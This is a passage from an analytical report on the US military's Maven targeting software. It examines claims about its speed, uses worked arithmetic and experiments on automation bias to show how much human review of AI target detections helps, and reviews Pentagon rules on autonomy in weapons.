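The study contains some evidence that soldiers kept their own judgment. Many distrusted the software at first, came to rely on it, and later switched off particular algorithms when they noticed their accuracy falling. Probasco calls this justified scepticism.

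### The tenfold and fivefold claims

The most quoted figures for Maven's speed come from one unnamed official at NGA. The official told Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. CSIS repeats the figures as a tenfold increase followed by a fivefold one, which together would be a fiftyfold increase.

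The published account doesn't give a year, war, command or staff size for the starting figure of "fewer than 100" targets a day. The figure looks much too low to cover everything US forces could attack in a day, since US-led aircraft were already striking hundreds of aimpoints a day in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It makes more sense as the output of a particular team or as a count of newly found targets. It is also unclear whether the official was counting targets that forces could "hit", as in Manson's book excerpt, or targets that the system could "process", as in GZERO Media's account, which also draws on Manson. Hitting a target requires an aircraft or a missile in addition to the staff and computers needed to process it.

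Wartime figures give the claims only modest support. When the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, it passed on 70 potential targets on some days and 267 on its best day, according to Kraus. In the war with Iran in 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours but averaged about 340 a day over 38 days. All of these figures are well below 5,000. This doesn't disprove the claim, because forces may run short of weapons or worthwhile targets before they run short of processing capacity.

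The 1,000 strikes on the first day don't prove the tenfold claim either. Planners can prepare the opening targets of a war months ahead, without fast software. Manson told Hendrix that the high number of strikes was not necessarily the result of AI.

The fivefold gain claimed for language models would have to come from steps other than finding targets, which these models don't do. To process five times as many targets with the same staff, they would have to eliminate 80 percent of the staff time that each target still took after computer vision was introduced. That is conceivable if people were spending most of their day reading reports and filling in forms. Drew Cukor's account of how long analysts once spent gathering data supports this, but Maven's shared map had presumably removed much of that work before the language models arrived.

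If a person spent just ten minutes checking each target, a rate of 5,000 a day would also require 833 hours of checking a day, or about 70 people on 12-hour shifts. A cell of 20 could not do that much checking, though the US military could easily find 70 people.

Other officials cite the time per target instead of the number per day. Stanley said the sequence in the demonstration used to take hours. Central Command has said that AI helps to cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. These claims don't establish the tenfold figure, because a faster handover won't produce more strikes if staff are waiting for a lawyer or an aircraft. A fair test would give similar teams the same targets, with and without the software, and record their speed and mistakes. No official has published such a test. Maven very probably saves a great deal of time, but the multipliers are best read as one insider's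 estimate.

### Users and the systems replaced

More than 100,000 people were using Maven Smart System by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes both numbers to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025, so the number of users grew about fivefold in 16 months. Mazol said the recent growth was partly due to the war with Iran, and that the Pentagon was extending the software to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. The total doesn't show how many people use the system daily or how many of them work on targets.

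Use of the language models grew much faster. At one point in the war they handled about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in a day, according to Breaking Defense. That is 200,000 to 400,000 tokens per user, depending on how many users there were by then. Few people type that much, so most of it was probably long documents or text produced by automated assistants.

Stanley said in March that staff had previously needed "eight or nine systems" for the work in the demonstration. By September the count had become "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The number probably varied between headquarters. Using one system saves staff from copying data between several, a common source of mistakes. But separate systems sometimes provided an independent check, and a wrong label in a shared system can appear on everyone's screen at once.

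With so many new users, training matters more. An army guide for commanders and their staff, quoted by Business Insider, says they will need "a cursory understanding of how these emerging systems function" to appreciate what the systems can and cannot do. That seems a low standard for people who approve targets. They should at least know what a confidence threshold is and which conditions make the models fail.

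## What a human check adds: the arithmetic and the experiments

A person who checks a model's detections can improve the list by rejecting false ones, if they keep most of the real ones and have time to look. An example with invented numbers shows how much each factor matters.

Suppose a detection model searches images that contain 10,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 90 of the launchers and 99 of the 9,900 other objects, or 1 percent of them. Because launchers are rare, only 48 percent of the 189 flags are right, even with this low rate of false alarms.

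A reviewer then checks every flag, passing 95 percent of the true ones and rejecting 80 percent of the false ones. About 86 launchers and 20 other objects get through, so precision rises sharply to 81 percent. Nearly one approved target in five is still not a launcher, and the reviewer has wrongly rejected four or five real launchers. Because the reviewer sees only flagged objects, the review cannot recover the 10 launchers that the model missed.

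If the same reviewer is in a hurry and accepts half of the flags unread, precision is only 60 percent.

A short formula gives the same results and makes it easy to try other numbers:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of true flags passed ÷ share of false flags passed)

Before the review, the odds that a flag is true are 90 to 99, or 0.91. The careful reviewer passes 95 percent of the true flags and 20 percent of the false ones, which multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. That raises them to 4.3, a probability of 81 percent. The hurried reviewer passes 97.5 percent of the true flags and 60 percent of the false ones, so the multiplier is only 1.6. A reviewer who accepts every flag has a multiplier of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

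The same careful reviewer can produce a bad list if real targets are rare enough. If the area held 10 launchers instead of 100, the model would flag 9 of them along with about 100 other objects. Review would raise precision from 8 percent to 30 percent, so most of the approved targets would still not be launchers.

Precision improves most when reviewers get better at rejecting false flags. In the original example, a reviewer who passed every true flag would raise precision only from 81 to 82 percent. A reviewer who rejected 90 percent of the false flags instead of 80 percent would raise it to 90 percent.

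### Two minutes per flag

If carefully checking each flag takes two minutes, one person needs more than six hours to check 189. The table shows the results if that person has less time and the unchecked flags go forward as targets.

| Flags read | Reviewing time | Launchers approved | Other objects approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 30 | 1 hour | 89 | 86 | 51% |
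| Half | 3 hours 9 minutes | 88 | 59 | 60% |
| All | 6 hours 18 minutes | 86 | 20 | 81% |

One hour of review hardly changes the list. The commander could instead hold every unread flag in a queue. Precision would then stay at 81 percent, but the reviewer would approve only about 14 launchers in the first hour, and some of the others might drive away. So someone has to decide in advance what happens to unread flags. This is also why the approval times reported from Gaza matter.

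In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 student test answers that an AI had graded, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Reviewers of targets could similarly spend most of their time on low-scoring flags and on vehicles that the model tends to confuse. However, the workshops recorded participants' opinions of each approach and didn't compare how many errors each one caught.

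Every row of the table except the first has a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of that phrase to reassure people without evidence that the human has any effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test, which is how much the oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the careful reviewer in the example removes 79 false targets and the hurried one removes 40.

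### When the person and the model make the same mistake

The example assumes that the reviewer rejects 80 percent of whatever false flags the model produces, which is probably optimistic. The false flags are the bushes and lorries that the model scored as most like launchers, and some of them will look like launchers to a person too.

Suppose 50 of the 99 false flags are good decoys, and the reviewer rejects only 20 percent of them but still rejects 80 percent of the other 49. About 50 false targets now get through instead of 20, and precision drops from 81 to 63 percent, almost as low as if the reviewer had left half of the flags unread.

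A second reviewer may not help much if they fall for the same decoys as the first. In that case, a second check would raise precision only from 63 to 66 percent. With the original rates and independent mistakes, it would raise precision from 81 to 95 percent.

People can also pick up a model's errors by working with it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. In the last of the three experiments, the mistakes did not become rarer with time, and they also spread to ambiguous images. An analyst who spends months with one detection model might share its blind spots in the same way, and the human check would get weaker without anyone noticing.

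The reviewer is most useful when they have information that the model didn't use, such as infrared images or earlier pictures of the same place. A reviewer who sees only the picture that the model scored is much more likely to repeat its mistake.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, or to overlook what it does not flag. Psychologists call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. In the example, a reviewer who approves a fuel lorry because the software put a box around it makes an error of commission. An analyst who stops searching the rest of the image, and so never finds the 10 launchers the software missed, makes an error of omission.

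The opposite problem, called disuse or algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that should be followed, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

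Calibrated reliance means following advice as much as its reliability justifies. The right amount depends on how likely the advice is to be right, what the person can see for themselves, and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

An identification device for infantry illustrates the calculation. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the person ahead could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Suppose, leaving civilians aside, that a soldier queries 100 friends and 100 enemies, and that a quarter of the friends' transponders fail. The device gets no reply from 25 friends and 100 enemies, so 80 percent of the people who don't reply are enemies.

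The soldier should then shoot if:

(how likely an enemy is to look like this ÷ how likely a friend is to look like this) > (chance of a friend ÷ chance of an enemy) × (harm of shooting a friend ÷ harm of sparing an enemy)

If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold on the right-hand side would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and the soldier should shoot unless the figure looks at least four times as much like a friend as like an enemy. If shooting a friend is four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 1, and the soldier should shoot only if the figure looks more like an enemy. If half of the transponders also fail, the threshold doubles to 2. A soldier with calibrated reliance would raise the threshold in this way as the device became less reliable.

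Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this reasoning in a simulated combat experiment. They recorded how often participants shot enemies and friends, worked out how willing each participant was to shoot, and compared this with the calculated optimum. The difference showed whether the participant relied on the device too much or too little. Bryant (2009) summarises the experiment for Canada's defence research agency in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

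Participants were bad at estimating how reliable the device was. They trusted it more if they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more if they trusted it, but the direct link between belief and reliance was weak. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

More accurate software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That makes sense, because someone who has seen 200 correct flags in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. The total number of mistakes may still fall, but the person will catch a smaller share of the software's remaining mistakes.

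### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, but they decided at random whether the advice was right.

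Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The rate must have been much higher when the adviser disagreed, because participants had no reason to change an answer the adviser had just confirmed.

The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The researchers measured background with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with a moderate background had a 25 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this peak as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

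I would be cautious about this interpretation, because changing an answer is only a mistake if the new answer is wrong.

Switching rates measure reliance on the algorithm, not bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is practically guessing has good reason to listen to an algorithm that has supposedly undergone extensive testing. The top of the scale also rests on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

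Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct during practice, compared with 52 percent for the survey group.

Cadets also followed bad advice less often than the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

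The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These rates probably exaggerate disuse, because they seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public, close to the 1,560 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice. If it did, a participant who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also warn that the measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

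Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when it was described as still in training (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

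*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher rate of bad reliance. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants recalled which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

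When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Across all these disagreements, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, little better than guessing. They were more likely to give way when they were unsure or had been wrong, so they didn't follow the robot blindly. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent.

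Whether this counts as overtrust depends on what participants could reasonably believe. On average, they were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, so switching would make sense if the robot was right more often than that. But they had no evidence that it was. The robot had described itself as fallible, and nobody told participants after each round who was right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless.

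The task probably explains part of the gap between these participants and the cadets. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the visible wings and tail with a guide. In the drone task, the image was gone and participants had to rely on memory. An analyst who still has the image on screen is more like the cadets, while an officer who sees only a board entry labelled "launcher" is more like Holbrook's participants.

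People may be less willing to accept a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But those were written comments, and people may defer to a machine more than they admit.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A reviewer can improve on the model and still do worse than some other arrangement. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

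People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. So AI usually helped people, but leaving the decision to the better one alone would often have been more accurate.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study by Cabrera and others:

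| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the software. For example, people who can't recognise a fake review also can't tell when the AI has misjudged a review.

If NGA's models do meet or exceed human performance on some images, an analyst's veto could make target identification in those images less accurate, so nobody should assume the check improves accuracy without measuring it. The analyst would still be useful, because they may have other intelligence about the site, and someone has to decide whether an attack is lawful.

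The results also varied enormously between experiments, and all of the studies came out before July 2023. In most of them, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person's choice was final. With targeting software, the model instead searches a large area and the person examines what it finds. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit.

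### Students, cadets and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary people are reasonable stand-ins for military personnel in their experiment because the task needs no expertise. The cadets' results count against this, since the cadets were better at the task and followed bad advice less.

The reason for the gap is harder to identify. Military education may have helped, but the cadets also took the survey three years later, after the public release of ChatGPT. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public. The cadets also received a small amount of course credit. Differences in measured AI background did not explain the gap. Cadets are not experienced imagery analysts, and no lives depended on their answers.

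Experiments with serving soldiers tend to be small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* used twelve soldiers. Bryant describes another experiment, in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village without an identification aid. The reservists were slightly more likely to mistake friends or neutral people for enemies when their instructions warned of a general threat.

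Bryant's team also planned a test in a field exercise but had to abandon it because organisers did not want to change their training plans to suit an experiment. At one promising exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who make many of the key identifications, were helping to run the event and so produced no data. The US Air Force's DASH trials of 2025 used AI in a more realistic military setting, but they tested battle planning rather than identification.

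Soldiers probably also follow bad advice sometimes, especially when they are unsure and have no way to check it, but the percentages from these experiments are unlikely to apply to them. An expert with good imagery could do much better than a cadet, or much worse if tired at the end of a 12-hour shift. None of the experiments measured errors of omission, in which people fail to find what a model has missed.

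### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March a missile hit a British Tornado and killed its two crew members, and in April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The system had misclassified both aircraft as incoming missiles.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, the system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. Such identification systems have the same weakness as the helmet transponder, because an aircraft that does not reply may be hostile, or it may have faulty equipment or the wrong codes.

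The crews had little independent information to catch the mistake. They could not see the aircraft and depended on the same radar data as the software. They also had a strong reason to fire, because hesitating over a real missile could have killed them and the people they were protecting.

The rarity of enemy missiles made matters worse, as the rarity of launchers does. Suppose a battery tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles, and its software mistakes only one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. The software will raise 10 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. Although it is right about 99.9 percent of the friendly aircraft, a crew would be wrong to trust its alarms that much.

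The crews' automation bias is not solely to blame. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior people write procedures telling personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those senior people are responsible. The two accidents also don't show how often Patriot crews correctly overruled the software, since avoided shootdowns attract much less attention.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

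Some of the best direct evidence supports telling users how reliable the software is. This worked in Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's experiment, and a later experiment in the same Canadian project tested ways to display the information. Participants told friends from enemies better when a symbol on the display faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined the device's reliability with the identification than when it showed the two separately.

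Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found that showing an AI's confidence had no significant benefit on average. One possible reason is that confidence scores are often misleading, whereas the Canadian researchers knew exactly how reliable their simulated device was. An army rarely knows how reliable its model is, because accuracy changes with terrain and weather, as Maven's did.

Telling soldiers about a system's bias can also change which mistakes they make, instead of simply reducing the number. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, gave soldiers software that was more likely to detect one type of target than another. Hollands told Motherboard, in *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, that people detected targets much better with the software, whatever its bias. But participants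 who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. This can be sensible. If software marks 80 percent of enemies and 40 percent of friends, and the two are equally common, two-thirds of the marked figures are enemies. A soldier who leans towards "enemy" when a figure is marked will be right more often, but will also misidentify more of the marked friends.

Another common suggestion is to ask people to judge before they see the advice. This forces them to look at the evidence and leaves a record of how often the software changed their minds, but it is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first and still reversed it in most cases where the advice differed. Horowitz and Kahn used the same order, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether the order helped. Judging first also takes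 longer, because the reviewer has to examine each object without the software's assessment.

The cadets' results are encouraging for training, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive it. The results from nine countries suggest that a short introduction to AI might increase reliance on it before deeper knowledge reduces that reliance. If so, the "cursory understanding" that the US Army asks of commanders in its guide may be close to the worst level of knowledge for them to have.

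Feedback may matter more than general lessons about AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. Other differences between the studies may account for these patterns, but it is plausible that feedback matters, because a convincing explanation is useful only to someone who has had a chance to learn when such explanations are wrong.

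Reviewers get poor feedback in war, because footage of a destroyed vehicle may not show whether it was a launcher or a fuel lorry. Exercises are a better place to learn, since the organisers know what every object is and can tell them the same day which flags they got wrong.

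## Rules on human judgment in the use of force

In the worked example, a careful reviewer removed 79 false targets and a hurried one only 40. A rule that only requires a person to take part would treat the two reviews as equal. The main American rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) replaced the original text. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

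### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. An operator may select a group, but it must be a specific one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count, so an officer who sends a drone to attack any launcher of a certain type is using an autonomous weapon.

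| What the officer does | Category | Senior review before use |
|---|---|---|
| Fires a missile at one launcher picked from an image | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Fires missiles at one particular column of launchers | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Sends an armed drone to attack any launcher of a given model in a valley | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Lets a ship's gun shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor watches | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | No, exempt |
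| Accepts a launcher that software ranks third on a target list | Not a weapon system | Outside the directive |

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous sometimes depends on tactics. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch qualifies if the crew follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. If the crew fire the same missile into a crowded area without such procedures, it no longer seems to fit the definition. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the review.

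The directive leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided bombs and anything that is not a weapon system.

### What "appropriate" requires

The central rule of the 2023 US policy is that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The policy's glossary defines terms such as "failure" and "state transition matrix", but not this phrase. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 policy.

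*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the usual interpretation, given by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. People have to be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but nobody has to control it manually. Under this reading, an officer could study the valley, decide to release the launcher-hunting drone and leave the rest to the drone.

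The directive also has more concrete requirements. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to use their judgment. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one person may supervise.

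There is a decent argument for leaving the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague. A sailor watching a ship's gun may have a few seconds before a missile hits, while an officer with a drone may have hours. If the Pentagon required individual approval of every target, it would have to give up the gun's automatic mode. The drawback is that the officials who decide what is appropriate belong to the department that wants the weapon.

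### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The third member is the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

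At the first stage, reviewers check the plans and design, including how the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second stage, tests must have shown that the controls, training and tactics let people exercise judgment, and that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. Lawyers must also have completed a review.

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds:

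- Supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or staffed bases from sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment such as missiles and not people.
- Supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably fall under the first exemption, which is worrying because Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. But the exemption removes only the senior review, so the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment and go through testing.

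An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This is one of the more useful rules in the directive, given how badly Maven's models did when they were moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, but it depends on somebody deciding that a change is substantial.

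The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues describe how Congress has gradually asked for more information. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, stating the reason for it, the weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last. An earlier act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Basumallik and colleagues recommend a further notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, because an open-ended waiver could otherwise continue for years without much scrutiny.

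### Testing duties

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, whichever purchasing route the programme uses and whether or not the Pentagon's operational test office oversees it. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that it is quick to reprogram with new data. After later software changes, they must check that safety features still work.

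So a fast-track programme outside the test office's oversight still has to run these tests, though perhaps with nobody independent checking the results. The directive also relies on that office to set standards for testing and for collecting data after a weapon enters service. In January 2026 the office had about half as many civilian staff as before the cuts.

Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive does not give a number for what is acceptable, and any such number would have to be different for a jammer than for a bomb.

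### How targeting software escapes the weapon review

Whether the directive covers some software functions depends on where they run. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software finds possible targets, cues them to an operator or prioritises selected targets. The testing and interface rules apply to these functions if they are built into a rocket launcher's fire-control computer. If they run on a headquarters server and an officer sends the results to the launcher, they seem to belong to a system that is not a weapon, and so to fall outside the directive.

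Yet the server can affect far more strikes. If a headquarters approves 1,000 "launchers" at the careful reviewer's precision of 81 percent, about 190 of them are something else. Even if every missile hit the vehicle its crew aimed at, nearly one strike in five would destroy the wrong thing.

Those 190 strikes might not even count as "unintended engagements", the accidents the directive aims to reduce. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A commander who mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher and approves a strike on it intends to hit that vehicle, but not to hit a lorry.

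The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as a weapon together with the equipment and people it needs to function. A lawyer might stretch that definition to include Maven Smart System. Every strike is subject to the law of war, the rules of engagement and an estimate of civilian harm, including strikes that use targeting software. But no rule requires senior officials to examine the software itself before it starts proposing targets.

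The House Armed Services Committee tried to fill this gap in its draft of the 2027 defence act. The summary in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes new rules for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The rules would cover approval, testing, human involvement and the ability to audit a system afterwards. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the AI covered includes software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them.

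Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He argued that a planning staff has built-in checks because it includes many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its plan. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favoured oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improved.

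The wording is also too broad, since even a weather forecast materially influences a decision to bomb. If the Pentagon applied the rules to every such tool, reviewers would have less time for the ones that nominate targets, so the rules would depend heavily on the proposed grading by risk.

The *HALO Act* (2026), a narrower bill proposed in the U.S. Senate by Senator Adam Schiff, covers AI that generates, prioritises or recommends targets only when an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system uses it. It too might not cover a targeting program on a server.

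### Human judgment or human control

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 put forward in 2013. They generally mean that a person should understand the target and its surroundings, be able to predict what the weapon will do, and have the time and means to stop it. American officials prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment" because "control" suggests that somebody has to steer the weapon or approve each shot. They argue that a machine may carry out a commander's intention more accurately than a person operating it manually.

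The directive does not forbid the drone in the valley, or any other type of autonomous weapon, if the senior officials approve it. The strictest version of meaningful human control would forbid the drone to attack until an operator had confirmed each launcher. A looser version might allow it to search an empty valley for an hour, but not a populated district for a week.

The International Committee of the Red Cross took one of the looser positions in 2021, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It recommended limiting the targets, duration and area of use of other autonomous weapons. Those rules could allow the launcher-hunting drone, but they would ban a drone that hunted infantry.

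Neither phrase works well for the case of the artillery officer who told Manson about pressing "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer approves every target, so the arrangement formally passes even the strict test. A better test would be to plant known false targets among the real ones in an exercise and count how many the officer rejects. A government could require a minimum score under either phrase.

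In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Kate Devitt proposes that commanders set out before an attack what an autonomous weapon may do and in which circumstances. She models this on advance directives, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak. Deciding in advance would give commanders time to think carefully, even if the fighting later moved too fast for that.

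The strongest objection is that circumstances may change. If refugees move into the valley overnight, a person or a system has to detect that the commander's instructions no longer fit, and in a fast battle that would often be the weapon itself. A model that cannot recognise the new situation will keep following the old instructions.

A human who acts as a machine's handler has a role like that of a military dog handler. The dog handler does not control each movement, but trains with the animal, learns its habits, decides when to release it and answers for the result. An operator could build up the same kind of practical knowledge of a machine. This fits the evidence that people rely on software more sensibly when they know how reliable it is and receive feedback. Unlike a dog, however, a model can change overnight when developers replace it. The new version may fail in different places,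 so experience with the old one could give the operator false confidence.

### The 2020 ethical principles

In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five principles for the Pentagon's use of AI, which the directive reproduces:

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
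- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** staff can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.

The principles cover the department's AI in general, so they apply to targeting software as well as weapons. The "traceable" principle would be the most useful to an analyst who wants to know why Maven drew a detection box around a bush. But the principles do not require a panel to approve a system, and most of them are open to interpretation.

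The 2023 directive still makes the ethical principles binding on AI in weapons. The defence act for 2026 also requires a Pentagon team to write a standard assessment for AI models by June 2027, which must cover, among other things, compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, meaning those in operational use with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily meets that threshold. Basumallik and colleagues point out that small systems do not, and this would include a specialised targeting tool with 40 users.

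The department's leaders have meanwhile put much more emphasis on speed. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told staff that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The strategy did not repeal the principles, but it makes officials less likely to delay a popular system because its data sources are hard to audit, especially while the office for responsible AI has so many unfilled posts.

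### The presidential order of June 2026

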